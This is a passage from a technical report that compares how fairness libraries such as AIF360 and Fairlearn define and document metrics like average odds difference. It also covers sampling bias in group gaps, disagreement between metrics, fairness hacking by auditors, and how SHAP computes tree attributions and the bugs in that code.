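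Dudík proposed adding an option to Fairlearn's existing function instead of creating a new function with a confusing name. Another developer finished the work after Eisenberg ran out of time. The option can now be set to "worst_case" or "mean", and both settings return 0.20 on the model with cancelling gaps.

On 23 April 2024, the user AndreFCruz opened AIF360 issue 528, objecting in the title that the metric "is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation". As of June 2026, the documentation still called the metric "a relaxed version of equality of odds" and contained the sentence about a value of 0.

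The word "relaxed" is defensible. A relaxation is a weaker condition that any model meeting the full condition also meets, and every model with equalized odds has an average odds difference of 0. The sentence about 0 is wrong because it infers the reverse, that a model with an average odds difference of 0 must have equalized odds.

That sentence dates back to at least 2019, when it appeared in the help page for *average_odds_difference* in raif360, the library's R interface. It is also in AIF360's documentation for version 0.3.0. In the source code of version 0.2.3, the signed and absolute functions are next to each other, and both descriptions include the sentence. It is true of the absolute function, so a developer may have copied it from that description to the signed function's.

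AIF360 recommends taking the absolute value of a difference before using it to rank models. This works for a single gap, such as the gap in TPR, but not for the average odds difference when the two gaps it averages have already cancelled to 0.

### Where the same formula and reading turn up

Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff* is documented with the same signed formula as AIF360's version. The documentation lists 0 as the desired value and −0.1 to 0.1 as the acceptable range. By that standard, the model that was always right for one group and always wrong for the other would get the ideal score of 0.

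In the page's own example, the differences in FPR and TPR partly cancel. The model is right about all four people in group a and wrong about four of the six in group b. Group a's FPR is lower by 1 and its TPR is higher by 0.33, so the function, which averages the two differences, returns −0.33. Averaging their absolute values would give 0.67, and taking the larger absolute value would give 1.0.

In Holistic AI's key, negative values mean bias against group a, even though the model makes no errors on that group. The key makes sense only if bias means receiving fewer positive predictions (50% of group a received them, against 83% of group b). An auditor concerned with errors would conclude from the same ten records that the model is biased against group b.

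IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a product page from July 2025, has the entry "At 0: Both groups have equal odds". The page is also inconsistent, because its introduction describes a difference in false positive and false negative rates, but it then gives formulas for false positive and true positive rates. The two combinations can give different results. In the example with cancelling gaps, the false negative rates are 0.40 and 0.20, so averaging the gaps in false positive and false negative rates gives 0.20, while AIF360's formula gives 0. IBM's *Average absolute odds difference metric* describes a safer alternative in the same product range.

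The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, keeps a catalogue of techniques for AI assurance. Its entry *Average Odds Difference* describes a value of 0 as "perfect fairness under the equalized odds criterion". This contradicts the entry's own list of limitations, which correctly warns that differences in false positive rate and true positive rate can cancel out and hide significant bias.

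The entry's reading list includes the paper by Yu and colleagues, which explains what a value of 0 does and doesn't mean. The entry also lists AIF360 and Fairlearn as implementations of the metric, but doesn't mention that they can return different values. A reader who audited a hiring algorithm, as the catalogue suggests, could get 0 from AIF360 and 0.20 from Fairlearn and have no explanation for the difference.

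The investment company Fidelity has a fairness library, Jurity, with yet another version. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* gives the formula for "Average Odds" with the TPR gap reversed:

½ × [(FPR group 1 − FPR group 2) + (TPR group 2 − TPR group 1)].

Reversing the TPR gap turns it into a gap in false negative rates, so this formula compares the model's error rates in each group, giving false positive and false negative rates equal weight. It returns 0.20 for the example that AIF360 scores as 0. But the gaps in this formula can also cancel out when one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. If group 1 had an FPR of 0.30 and a TPR of 0.80, and group 2 had 0.10 and 0.60, Fidelity's formula would return 0 and AIF360's would return 0.20.

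The hiring model is a milder case of this kind, since both of women's rates are lower than men's. Applying each documented formula to both models, with women as group a or group 1, gives:

| Metric | Model with cancelling gaps | Hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360, average odds difference | 0 | −0.15 |
| Holistic AI, average odds difference | 0 | −0.15 |
| Fidelity, average odds | 0.20 | 0.05 |
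| AIF360, average odds error | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference, mean | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Fairlearn, equalized odds difference, worst case | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| yardstick, equalized odds | 0.20 | 0.20 |

### Coding errors, conventions and wrong descriptions

None of these differences is a proven coding error. AIF360's source code adds the signed FPR gap to the signed TPR gap and halves the total, as its documented formula requires. The code would therefore pass a test that compared its output with the formula, even for the model that is always wrong about one group.

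Most of the differences are conventions. A library can reasonably divide the lower selection rate by the higher or keep a fixed order, and report either the worst gap or the average. The average is lower whenever the two gaps differ in size, so a company could choose it to make a model look better. An auditor should report the library's version, the function, the settings and the group treated as privileged. Without these details, "equalized odds difference: 0.15" could describe the hiring model under Fairlearn's "mean" setting or a fairer model under the default.

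AIF360's documentation describes a value of 0 incorrectly, and so do IBM and the Turing Institute if their metric uses AIF360's formula. In terms of the four levels of validity, the code is correct but the definition doesn't fit the concept. The description could easily be corrected to say that a value of 0 is necessary for equalized odds but does not establish it. Correcting the effects would be harder because, unlike a bug fix, a new description doesn't change the library's output. An auditor who has already reported "equality of odds" because the value was 0 would get the same value on rerunning the audit, so the result wouldn't prompt a correction.

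### Published runs of the libraries side by side

Comparing AIF360 and Fairlearn metric by metric on the same predictions would have exposed most of these differences, but the closest published studies had other aims. *Fair Enough* (2021) collected 30 metrics from AIF360, Fairlearn and a third library, Fairkit-learn, and listed which library offers each one. It then computed the metrics on real data, repeating the experiments 25 times, to find groups of metrics that rise and fall together. This compares different metrics with each other, and doesn't test whether two libraries give the same value for the same metric.

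*Analyzing Fairness of Computer Vision and Natural Language Processing Models* (2024) applied both libraries to the same models, including a text model with 98.14% accuracy. The study used the AIF360 results for that model, which include the average odds difference, as a baseline for measuring how six mitigation algorithms changed its fairness and accuracy.

*RISED* (2026) shows how much the choice of groups can affect a fairness metric. It presents a framework for evaluating medical decision-support systems and compares the framework's output with that of Fairlearn 0.13 on one model. Fairlearn gave a demographic parity difference of 0.086 and an equalized odds difference of 0.113. Both tools also measured the gap between groups in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The gap was 0.031 in Fairlearn and 0.059 in RISED. The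 paper attributes the difference to the choice of groups, because the Fairlearn run compared people by race only, while RISED also considered sex, age and insurance.

A close match between two libraries' results can be weaker evidence that a metric is coded correctly than it seems, because one library may use the other's code. Oracle's library relies on AIF360 for its more complicated metrics, according to a comment in *Source code for guardian_ai.fairness.metrics.model*. An auditor who ran one of those metrics in both libraries would get matching numbers from the same code, and any fault in AIF360 would affect both.

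## How small samples and the choice of metric change a fairness result

A library with correct code and accurately documented metrics can still produce misleading results, because an audit covers only a sample of the people the model will affect, and because someone has to choose the metric, the groups and the records. A different sample or a different choice can turn a pass into a fail.

### Why the largest gap is usually too large

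Take a model that shortlists every applicant with probability 0.5, regardless of group. An audit of 50 people per group will rarely find exactly 25 shortlisted in each. The rate observed in one group has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.071.

With two groups, the difference between the observed rates has a standard deviation of 0.071 × √2 = 0.10. This difference averages zero because either group is equally likely to have the higher observed rate. But when the gap is reported without its sign, positive and negative differences no longer cancel. The average absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected gap is about 0.08.

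With eight groups, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest of eight rates from the highest. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of eight independent normal values is about 2.85 standard deviations, and 2.85 × 0.071 is about 0.20. The lowest rate is typically near 0.40 and the highest near 0.60, so the lowest-to-highest ratio is about 0.66. The same arithmetic gives the expected gap for other sizes, although the true gap is always zero:

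| People per group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 800 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

How to interpret a gap of 0.20 therefore depends on the number and size of the groups. The hiring audit found that gap in selection rates between 100 women and 100 men. Randomly shuffling the labels "woman" and "man" would produce a gap that large only about 6 times in 1,000. With eight groups of 50, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.20 between the highest and lowest selection rates.

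The bias is largest when the true gap is small. If two groups of 50 have true rates of 0.40 and 0.60, the expected gap is almost exactly 0.20, because chance seldom reverses the order of the observed rates. AIF360's signed difference between two fixed groups avoids the bias, but taking its absolute value, as AIF360 recommends for ranking models, reintroduces it.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the largest gap between any two groups, which Fairlearn uses. They proved that some of these measures overstate the differences on average, and found that all six did so in simulations that divided 5,000 people into between five and 150 groups. As a result, a model tends to look less fair across an attribute with many categories than across one with few. A company might conclude that its model treats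 speakers of 40 languages less equally than 15 age groups, and accept a less accurate model to fix a disparity that doesn't exist.

The paper recommends measuring the variance between groups, because its bias is easy to calculate. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. In the example with groups of 50, each rate has a sampling variance of 0.005, so the observed variance averages 0.005, and subtracting 0.005 gives the correct answer of zero. However, few readers can interpret a variance. In one of the paper's simulations, the groups' true performance ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, but the variance is only 0.055. The correction also doesn't work for the largest gap, which is the figure Fairlearn users see.

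### Whether the libraries report an interval

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change with another sample. Lum and colleagues noted in 2022 that Fairlearn didn't quantify uncertainty. Fairlearn's *v0.10.0* release notes later announced intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the audit data, with replacement, and recalculating the metric on each. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* guide says that a metric without an interval "should be regarded with suspicion". Yet both relevant settings are empty by default, so MetricFrame returns no interval unless the user asks for one.

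Other libraries vary in how they report uncertainty. An example in AIF360's *Getting Started* passes true labels and predictions to a metric and gets back one number. EquiBoots' *Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation* describes a library built around bootstrapping, but users have to turn it on. *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, describes an R package that provides an interval for each metric, but only for protected attributes with two groups.

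For the hiring audit, the usual formula for the difference between two proportions gives these intervals:

| | Women | Men | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 20 points | 7 to 33 |
| TPR | 24 of 40 | 40 of 50 | 20 points | 1 to 39 |
| FPR | 6 of 60 | 10 of 50 | 10 points | −3 to 23 |

The gaps in selection rate and true positive rate are both 20 points, but the evidence for the true positive rate gap is much weaker because it is based on 90 people. The data are compatible with no gap in false positive rate.

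Bootstrapping doesn't remove the upward bias in the largest gap between groups, and can add to it. The observed rates already contain sampling noise, and resampling adds about as much again. In the example with eight groups of 50, the true gap is 0, the observed gap averages 0.20, and the gaps in the bootstrap samples average about 0.28. An interval built from the bootstrap gaps could easily exclude the true value.

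Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups with equal true performance, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, the 95% bootstrap intervals for that variance never contained zero. Subtracting the sampling variance once didn't help, but when they also subtracted the noise that resampling adds, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time. On the Adult data, the uncorrected intervals suggested differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups, while the corrected intervals included zero for both.

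*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for very small groups. If a group has four members and the model selected all four, every resample of that group also has a selection rate of 100%. The interval then has zero width, which suggests certainty even though four people provide very little evidence about the group's true selection rate.

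### Which metrics agree, and which hardly move

More data would narrow the intervals, but metrics can also disagree about the same model. *Fair Enough*, the 2021 study mentioned earlier, measured how often its 30 metrics disagreed. AIF360 has all 30, Fairkit-learn has 16 and Fairlearn has seven.

The study used seven datasets with 297 to 48,842 records each. It trained three models on each dataset, one an ordinary logistic regression and two using AIF360's mitigation methods. Across 25 splits of the data, the 26 metrics that use a model's predictions formed seven clusters of metrics that varied together, and the four metrics that describe a dataset formed three.

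The study counted a result as fair if it fell between −0.1 and 0.1 for metrics with an ideal value of 0, or between 0.8 and 1.2 for metrics with an ideal value of 1. It attributes these ranges to AIF360. The share of the 26 metrics on which the ordinary model counted as unfair ranged from 23% on a dataset of student grades to 77% on a dataset of Titanic passengers. On the Adult data, a mitigation method called reweighing moved 13 metrics towards their ideal values and 13 away from them.

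Some of this disagreement comes from the bands and not from different ideas of fairness. AIF360's generalized entropy index gives each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongful rejection, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful acceptance, then measures how unequal the benefits are. The coefficient of variation, as *Fair Enough* lists it, is twice the square root of the same index. The two numbers contain identical information, but on the heart disease data the index was 0.091, which counts as fair, and the coefficient was 0.602, which counts as unfair. (The standard coefficient of variation is the square root of twice the index, so the listed formula is also about 41% too high.)

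Other ratings in the study are wrong. On the German credit data, it rates the TPR difference fair and the false negative rate difference unfair, although one is always the exact negative of the other. It also treats the overall selection rate as a fairness metric with an ideal value of 0, which only a model that rejects everyone could reach, and rates it unfair on all seven datasets.

*Fair Enough* also found that two clusters of metrics barely responded to changes in the data or the model. One cluster contains six metrics that compare average benefits between groups. Every dataset came out as fair on four of them. On the COMPAS data, which cover criminal defendants in Florida, the groups' true positive rates differed by 27 percentage points, but the between-group entropy index was only 0.002.

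The hiring model shows why the index is so low. Women's average benefit is 0.90, because the model wrongly rejects 16 of 100 women and wrongly accepts six. Men's is 1.00, because their ten wrongful rejections and ten wrongful acceptances cancel out. The index squares each group's relative distance from the overall average and halves the mean of the squares, giving 0.0014. For the index to fall outside a band of ±0.1, two equally sized groups with an overall average of 1 would need very different average benefits, one below about 0.55 and the other above about 1.45. Hardly any real model would fail such a test. *Fair Enough* concludes that auditors may ignore these metrics, but the problem lies at least as much in the band as in the metrics.

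Later comparisons suggest that the clusters may not hold for other data. *FairGridSearch* (2024) found that the correlations between fairness metrics vary substantially across datasets. On the Adult and COMPAS data, one metric tended to rise when the others fell. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that no measure of individual fairness consistently ranked models in the same order as measures of group fairness, so neither kind can substitute for the other.

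The proportions of groups and outcomes in the data can also affect a fairness result. *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024) compares measures on eight properties, including whether a perfect score stays equally likely as these proportions change. For several of the measures, the likelihood changes, so a perfect score can be easier to get on one dataset than on another.

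Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, reports high disagreement between metrics for two face recognition models, but the evidence is weak. The "demographic" groups are people grouped by the first letter of their names. The disagreement index also compares accuracy directly with error rates, although high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. In the paper's table of four groups, accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate all rank the groups in the same order from best to worst. Full agreement should give an index of 0, but the formula gives about 0.91 for the table as printed.

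### When calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some disagreements would remain with perfect data and sensible bands. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for a model that gives each person a probability:

- Calibration: in each group, of the people who score 0.8, 80% are actual positives, and likewise for every other score.
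- Balance for positives: actual positives have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for negatives: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate (the share of actual positives).

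A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its positives and y the average score of its negatives. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate:

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, and therefore p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups, which makes the right-hand side the same for both, so p must be the same too. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, where the model is always right and the right-hand side is undefined because it divides by zero.

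For a numerical example, suppose 50% of 100 men and 40% of 120 women are qualified, and a calibrated model uses only two scores:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 40, of whom 32 are qualified |
| Score of 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 80, of whom 16 are qualified |

Men and women with the same score are equally likely to be qualified. But if the company shortlists everyone who scores 0.8, it shortlists 40 of the 50 qualified men (80%) and 32 of the 48 qualified women (67%). The false positive rate is 20% for men and 11% for women. Moving some women across the threshold could equalise these rates, but shortlisted men and women would then no longer be equally likely to be qualified.

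Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can approximately meet all three conditions only when prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their paper describes a dispute over such conditions in the COMPAS risk score. Critics showed that the score made more false positive errors about black defendants, and its defenders correctly replied that it was calibrated. The theorem doesn't establish which condition should take priority, and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes the result as a difficult choice for stakeholders.

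### One model, many audits

After an auditor picks a metric, many smaller choices remain. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, repeats the work under every combination of plausible choices and reports all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applied this method to models that predict whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. Combining the options for nine design decisions, such as which features to use and where to set the cut-off, produced 61,440 versions of the model.

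They then evaluated each version in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The evaluations differed in whether they pooled racial minorities, left out some groups, or used only part of the test data, such as one county or just citizens. Every evaluation used Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest results were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 in the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

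Tiny groups probably explain much of these figures. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, which would be three people in a test set of 30,000. If only one of them is an actual positive, the group's TPR must be 0 or 1, and the largest gap will be large however the model performs for everyone else. Pooling the minority groups or leaving out the smallest one removes the extreme value.

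Not all 28 evaluations are defensible, either. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out groups, and a single county can't represent a whole state. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026), which reanalyses three multiverse studies from social science, argues that only choices someone is prepared to defend should count. Removing the others reversed one of the original conclusions. The 94.51% is therefore best read as a measure of what someone determined to manipulate the result could achieve, since a careful auditor would face a narrower range.

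How to treat incomplete records is another such choice, and AIF360 and some other libraries make it for the user. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) found that Aequitas and two other libraries also removed incomplete records or columns, or expected the user to have done so. In three commonly used datasets, values were not missing at random. The incomplete records usually showed smaller gaps between groups than the rest, so dropping them can make a dataset look less fair than it is.

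Retraining a model can also change its fairness result. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, trained neural networks 16 times with the same data, settings and random seed. Small differences in the order of the computer's arithmetic still produced different models. For one method, the gap in selection rates ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For a second method, a disparity measure was 17.9% in one run and 20.4% in another, on either side of a 20% threshold. An audit of one trained model therefore doesn't cover a retrained version of it.

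Changes in how a computer does the arithmetic matter much less if the trained model stays fixed. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on different processors and at different numerical precision. Changing only the arithmetic altered some individual decisions but none of the verdicts in their main, unweighted tests. Serving a language model in a compressed 8-bit format had a larger effect. The compressed model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its equalized odds gap fell from 0.0515 to 0.0394, which turned a fail into a pass at a tolerance of 0.05. Whenever a configuration changed a verdict at a threshold set in advance, the sampling interval already included that threshold, so an auditor who had calculated the interval would have known that the verdict was fragile.

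### Selecting the favourable result

A company that runs many versions of an audit can choose to publish only the best result. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. It describes two forms of the practice. An auditor can keep one metric while adding or removing protected attributes, or search through metrics for one that makes the model look fair. Remedies for p-hacking can limit the misuse of a single metric, but according to the paper, countermeasures against searching through metrics are still at an early stage.

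The hiring model shows how easy such a search is. The company could publish the 2-point accuracy gap or the between-group entropy index of 0.0014 instead of the 20-point TPR gap, and call the model fair. A respected library calculated both of those smaller figures correctly.

Simson and colleagues show that changing the groups or the test data can be enough to change a fairness result, even when the metric stays the same. They propose multiverse analysis as a defence, because a reader who sees all 28 results can tell whether the company picked a flattering one. This works only if the company doesn't also choose which results the analysis includes.

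### What a toolkit should report

Much of the disagreement between metrics is legitimate because they reflect different values. Selection rates are compared across all applicants, while true positive rates (TPR) are compared only across qualified ones. *Fair Enough* makes the same point with cancer screening, where the false negative rate should take priority because a missed cancer is far worse than a false alarm. Averaging such metrics into one score would hide the decision about which values matter most, which people should make openly.

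This defence applies to the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, but not to an index of 0.091 and a coefficient of 0.602 that lead to opposite verdicts on the same information, or to a gap that arises by chance across eight small groups. It also doesn't justify choosing the metric after seeing the results, because the company can then pick whichever value its model satisfies.

A toolkit can help by printing the counts behind every rate. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) calls for these counts, an interval for each estimate, and each group's TPR and FPR. It also notes that separate intervals for TPR and FPR don't give a joint guarantee about both. Toolkits should show intervals by default and report the gap that chance alone would produce for groups of the sizes being compared. They should stop using a single band for metrics on different scales.

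The output should also include the choices behind the result. Zhang and Chu propose that auditors declare the groups, weights, tests and computing configurations before scoring, then report the range of results across configurations separately from the sampling uncertainty. The same format would suit other choices, such as how to treat incomplete records. Even with a complete report, someone still has to decide what to do about a gap. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) observes that most methods report an interval but give no rule for choosing among mitigation, monitoring, collecting more data and doing nothing.

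For the hiring audit, the entry for selection rates might read: "30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men were selected, a gap of 20 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 33). Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points. Excluding incomplete records, the gap is 15 points."

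## SHAP: how the values are computed and where the code has given wrong ones

A SHAP attribution depends on what the model would predict if some of its inputs were unknown. Nobody can observe that prediction, and SHAP has more than one way of working it out. The choice of method can change which feature appears to matter most.

### The formula and what it leaves open

Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

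φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ × [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(1 and 2) − v(2)].

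The worked example in the hiring audit assumed values for the applicant's expected score when only her experience or only her test result was known. A real library has to compute those two values, and the Shapley formula doesn't specify how. The library can't run a hiring model on experience alone, because the model accepts only complete records.

The library therefore needs a rule for handling absent features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms, which differ in this rule and in how they avoid going through every set of features. Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, co-wrote the paper.

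### Three rules for unknown features

The conditional rule averages the model's predictions over people who share the known values. For example, if the only known value is an applicant's ten years of experience, the rule averages over applicants with ten years of experience. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP this way in 2017. The average is hard to estimate when several features are known, because few people in the data match on all of them.

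The interventional rule, which Chen and colleagues call marginal, keeps the applicant's known values and fills in the rest from other people's records in a background dataset, whether or not those people resemble her. The calculation is easier, but it can create implausible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.

The path-dependent rule works only for decision trees. Starting at the top of the tree, it takes the branch that fits the applicant whenever a split uses a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it takes both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. The tree already stores the record counts, so the rule needs no background data.

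The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose half of all applicants are experienced, and the experienced applicants are exactly those over 40. A decision tree gives 100 points for experience and 0 otherwise, ignoring age. For an experienced applicant, the conditional rule gives an expected score of 100 from either her experience or her age alone, so each feature gets 25 of the 50 points that separate her from the average. Under the interventional rule, fixing her age doesn't change the expected score, so experience gets all 50 points and age gets 0. The path-dependent rule also gives age 0, because the tree never splits on it.

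Neither answer would settle a fairness question by itself. An auditor who used the conditional rule might wrongly accuse the company of scoring people on age. One who used the interventional rule might report that age has no influence, although every applicant over 40 scores 100 and every younger one scores 0.

Some methods use a single baseline record instead of averaging over many. Chen and colleagues show that the resulting attributions can depend on how a feature is coded. Their example is a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with a baseline of zero for every feature. A man's gender gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the models for the two codings make identical predictions.

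### Two identical trees with different explanations

Issue 2345 in SHAP's public issue list concerns a dataset of 1,000 records with two yes-or-no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 100 |

Each feature adds 50 points, and the average outcome is 50. Swapping the names of the features would change neither the data nor the outcomes, so a record with both features present should get equal attributions.

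Two scikit-learn decision trees, trained with different random seeds, both reproduce the outcomes perfectly. Tree A splits on the first feature and then on the second, and tree B does the reverse. Either feature is an equally good first split, so the seed determines which one is used. For the record (1, 1), SHAP's tree method returned attributions of 32.5 and 17.5 for tree A, and 17.5 and 32.5 for tree B.

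The expected predictions under each rule show where the difference comes from:

| What is known about the record (1, 1) | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent, tree A | Path-dependent, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First feature only | 90 | 75 | 90 | 75 |
| Second feature only | 90 | 75 | 75 | 90 |
| Both features | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attributions | 25 and 25 | 25 and 25 | 32.5 and 17.5 | 17.5 and 32.5 |

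Under the conditional rule, 500 records have a 1 for the first feature. Of these, 100 have an outcome of 50 and 400 have an outcome of 100, for an average of 90. The interventional rule fills in the second feature from all 1,000 records, half of which have a 1, so the average is ½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = 75. Both rules treat the two features alike and give each of them 25 points:

- Conditional: ½ × (90 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 90) = 25.
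- Interventional: ½ × (75 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 75) = 25.

Under the path-dependent rule, if only the first feature is known, the record goes down the right-hand branch at the top of tree A. The next split is on the second feature, which is unknown. Of the 500 training records that reached that split, 100 went one way and 400 the other, so the expected prediction is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 90.

If only the second feature is known, the unknown feature is the one at the top. Half of all training records went each way there, so the method gives each branch a weight of ½. On both branches it then follows the known second feature, reaching 50 on one side and 100 on the other, for an average of 75. This is the step where the order of splits enters. Among records with a 1 for the second feature, 80% also have a 1 for the first, but the weights at the top of the tree ignore that, because the split on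 the second feature comes later. Tree A thus yields the conditional answer for the feature at the top and the interventional answer for the one below it. The attributions are

- first feature: ½ × (90 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 75) = 32.5;
- second feature: ½ × (75 − 50) + ½ × (100 − 90) = 17.5.

In tree B the features swap places, and so do their attributions. If the features were experience and a skills test, the company would tell an applicant either that her experience counted almost twice as much as her test or the opposite, depending on the seed, even though her score would be 100 in both cases.

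Checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem, since both pairs add up to 50. Comparing libraries reveals it only if they use different rules. SHAP's Exact explainer, which goes through every set of features under the interventional rule, returned 25 and 25 for both trees. So did ACVTree, which implements the conditional method of *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021). FastTreeSHAP, a faster implementation of the path-dependent rule, reproduced the unequal values.

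The asymmetry depends on the correlation between the features. With 250 records in each row of the dataset, all three rules would give 25 and 25. SHAP's tutorial on simple tree models uses two unrelated features, and the outcome is 1 only if both are 1. Each feature correctly gets 0.375, so the example gives readers no reason to suspect that the order of splits can matter.

Real models usually combine many trees. If some start with one feature and some with the other, the differences may partly cancel, but nothing guarantees this.

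### Whether the tree method is exact

A user reported a similar example on the GitHub page of a textbook that had described TreeSHAP, SHAP's algorithm for trees, as computing exact Shapley values. The user had trained a single tree on symmetric data, found unequal attributions, and opened a discussion titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*. Another participant linked to a proof that the problem TreeSHAP was meant to solve is #P-hard, which means nobody expects to find a fast exact method for it in general. A method that is both fast and exact must therefore be solving an easier problem.

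Lundberg replied that causal reasoning can justify breaking the dependence between features, even though assuming independence may look like a terrible approximation. He described a trade-off between being "true to the data", which means never feeding the model unrealistic records, and being "true to the model", which means never giving credit to a feature just because it correlates with another. When two features are perfectly correlated and the model uses only one, the only way to find out which by changing inputs is to try combinations that never occur in the data.

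This is a good defence of the interventional rule, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) proves in detail that SHAP's algorithm for that rule works. The defence is weaker for the path-dependent rule, which in the two-tree example is not consistently true to either the data or the model.

The path-dependent method can still be defended as exact for its own rule. Given the expected predictions of 50, 90, 75 and 100 for tree A, the Shapley values are 32.5 and 17.5. In terms of the four levels of validity, the code is correct and the problem is definition fit. Users take an attribution to describe what a model computes, but under the path-dependent rule it also depends on how a particular tree arranges the computation.

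SHAP's documentation for TreeExplainer, which handles tree models, calls Tree SHAP "fast and exact" under several possible assumptions about how features depend on each other. That is accurate, but the page doesn't warn that equivalent trees can receive different attributions. Since version 0.47, the default setting has been "auto", which uses the interventional rule if the user supplies background data and otherwise uses the path-dependent rule, whose results depend on the order of splits.

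The default used to be called "interventional". The two trees in issue 2345 got path-dependent values under that older default because the call supplied no background data. An audit report that says only "default settings" can therefore leave readers unsure which rule produced its charts, and for older versions even the setting's name may indicate the wrong rule.

Supplying background data solves the problem of split order, but the attributions then depend on which records are chosen. In the two-feature example, the attributions for (1, 1) are 0 and 0 if every background record has both features, and 50 and 50 if every record has neither. A company could make a feature look unimportant by comparing an applicant with people who share it.

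The size of the background also affects the values. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random records. With 100, the share that has a given feature varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so an attribution of 25 has a standard deviation of 2.5. SHAP sometimes draws a smaller sample from the user's background. Since version 0.52.0, it has logged a message when this happens, but Python hides messages at that level by default.

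### Repairs that changed values

Issue 2345 is about a rule that SHAP applied correctly. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) also record bugs that made the library's results differ from what its chosen rule required. The table lists some fixes since 2024 that could have changed an audit's numbers.

| Version and date | What the release repaired | Whose results it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44.1, January 2024 | Interaction values for CatBoost regression models | Users who reported how pairs of features work together in these models |
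| 0.47.0, March 2025 | Logit (log-odds) errors in KernelExplainer, which works with any kind of model | Users who explained probabilities on the log-odds scale |
| 0.47.1, March 2025 | Incorrect values for missing data in tree models from newer scikit-learn versions | Users whose records had gaps |
| 0.51.0, March 2026 | Path-dependent results of "not a number" with small background datasets | Users who combined that rule with a small background |
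| 0.52.0, May 2026 | On graphics processors (GPUs): the route of missing values through XGBoost trees, and the starting values for models with several classes | Users of the GPU version with missing data or more than two classes |

Missing values deserve the most attention, because two of the repairs concern them and they are common in real records. When XGBoost trains a tree, it chooses a branch at each split for records that lack the feature. If the explanation code sends such a record down the other branch, it explains a prediction the model didn't make. Suppose a split on the skills test leads to a score of 0.2 on the left and 0.6 on the right, and the model sends applicants without a test result to the right. Code that sent them left would explain a score of 0.2, although the model gave them 0.6.

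Such a fault can also affect groups unequally. In the earlier example of incomplete records, a routing fault could have produced wrong explanations for twice as many women as men.

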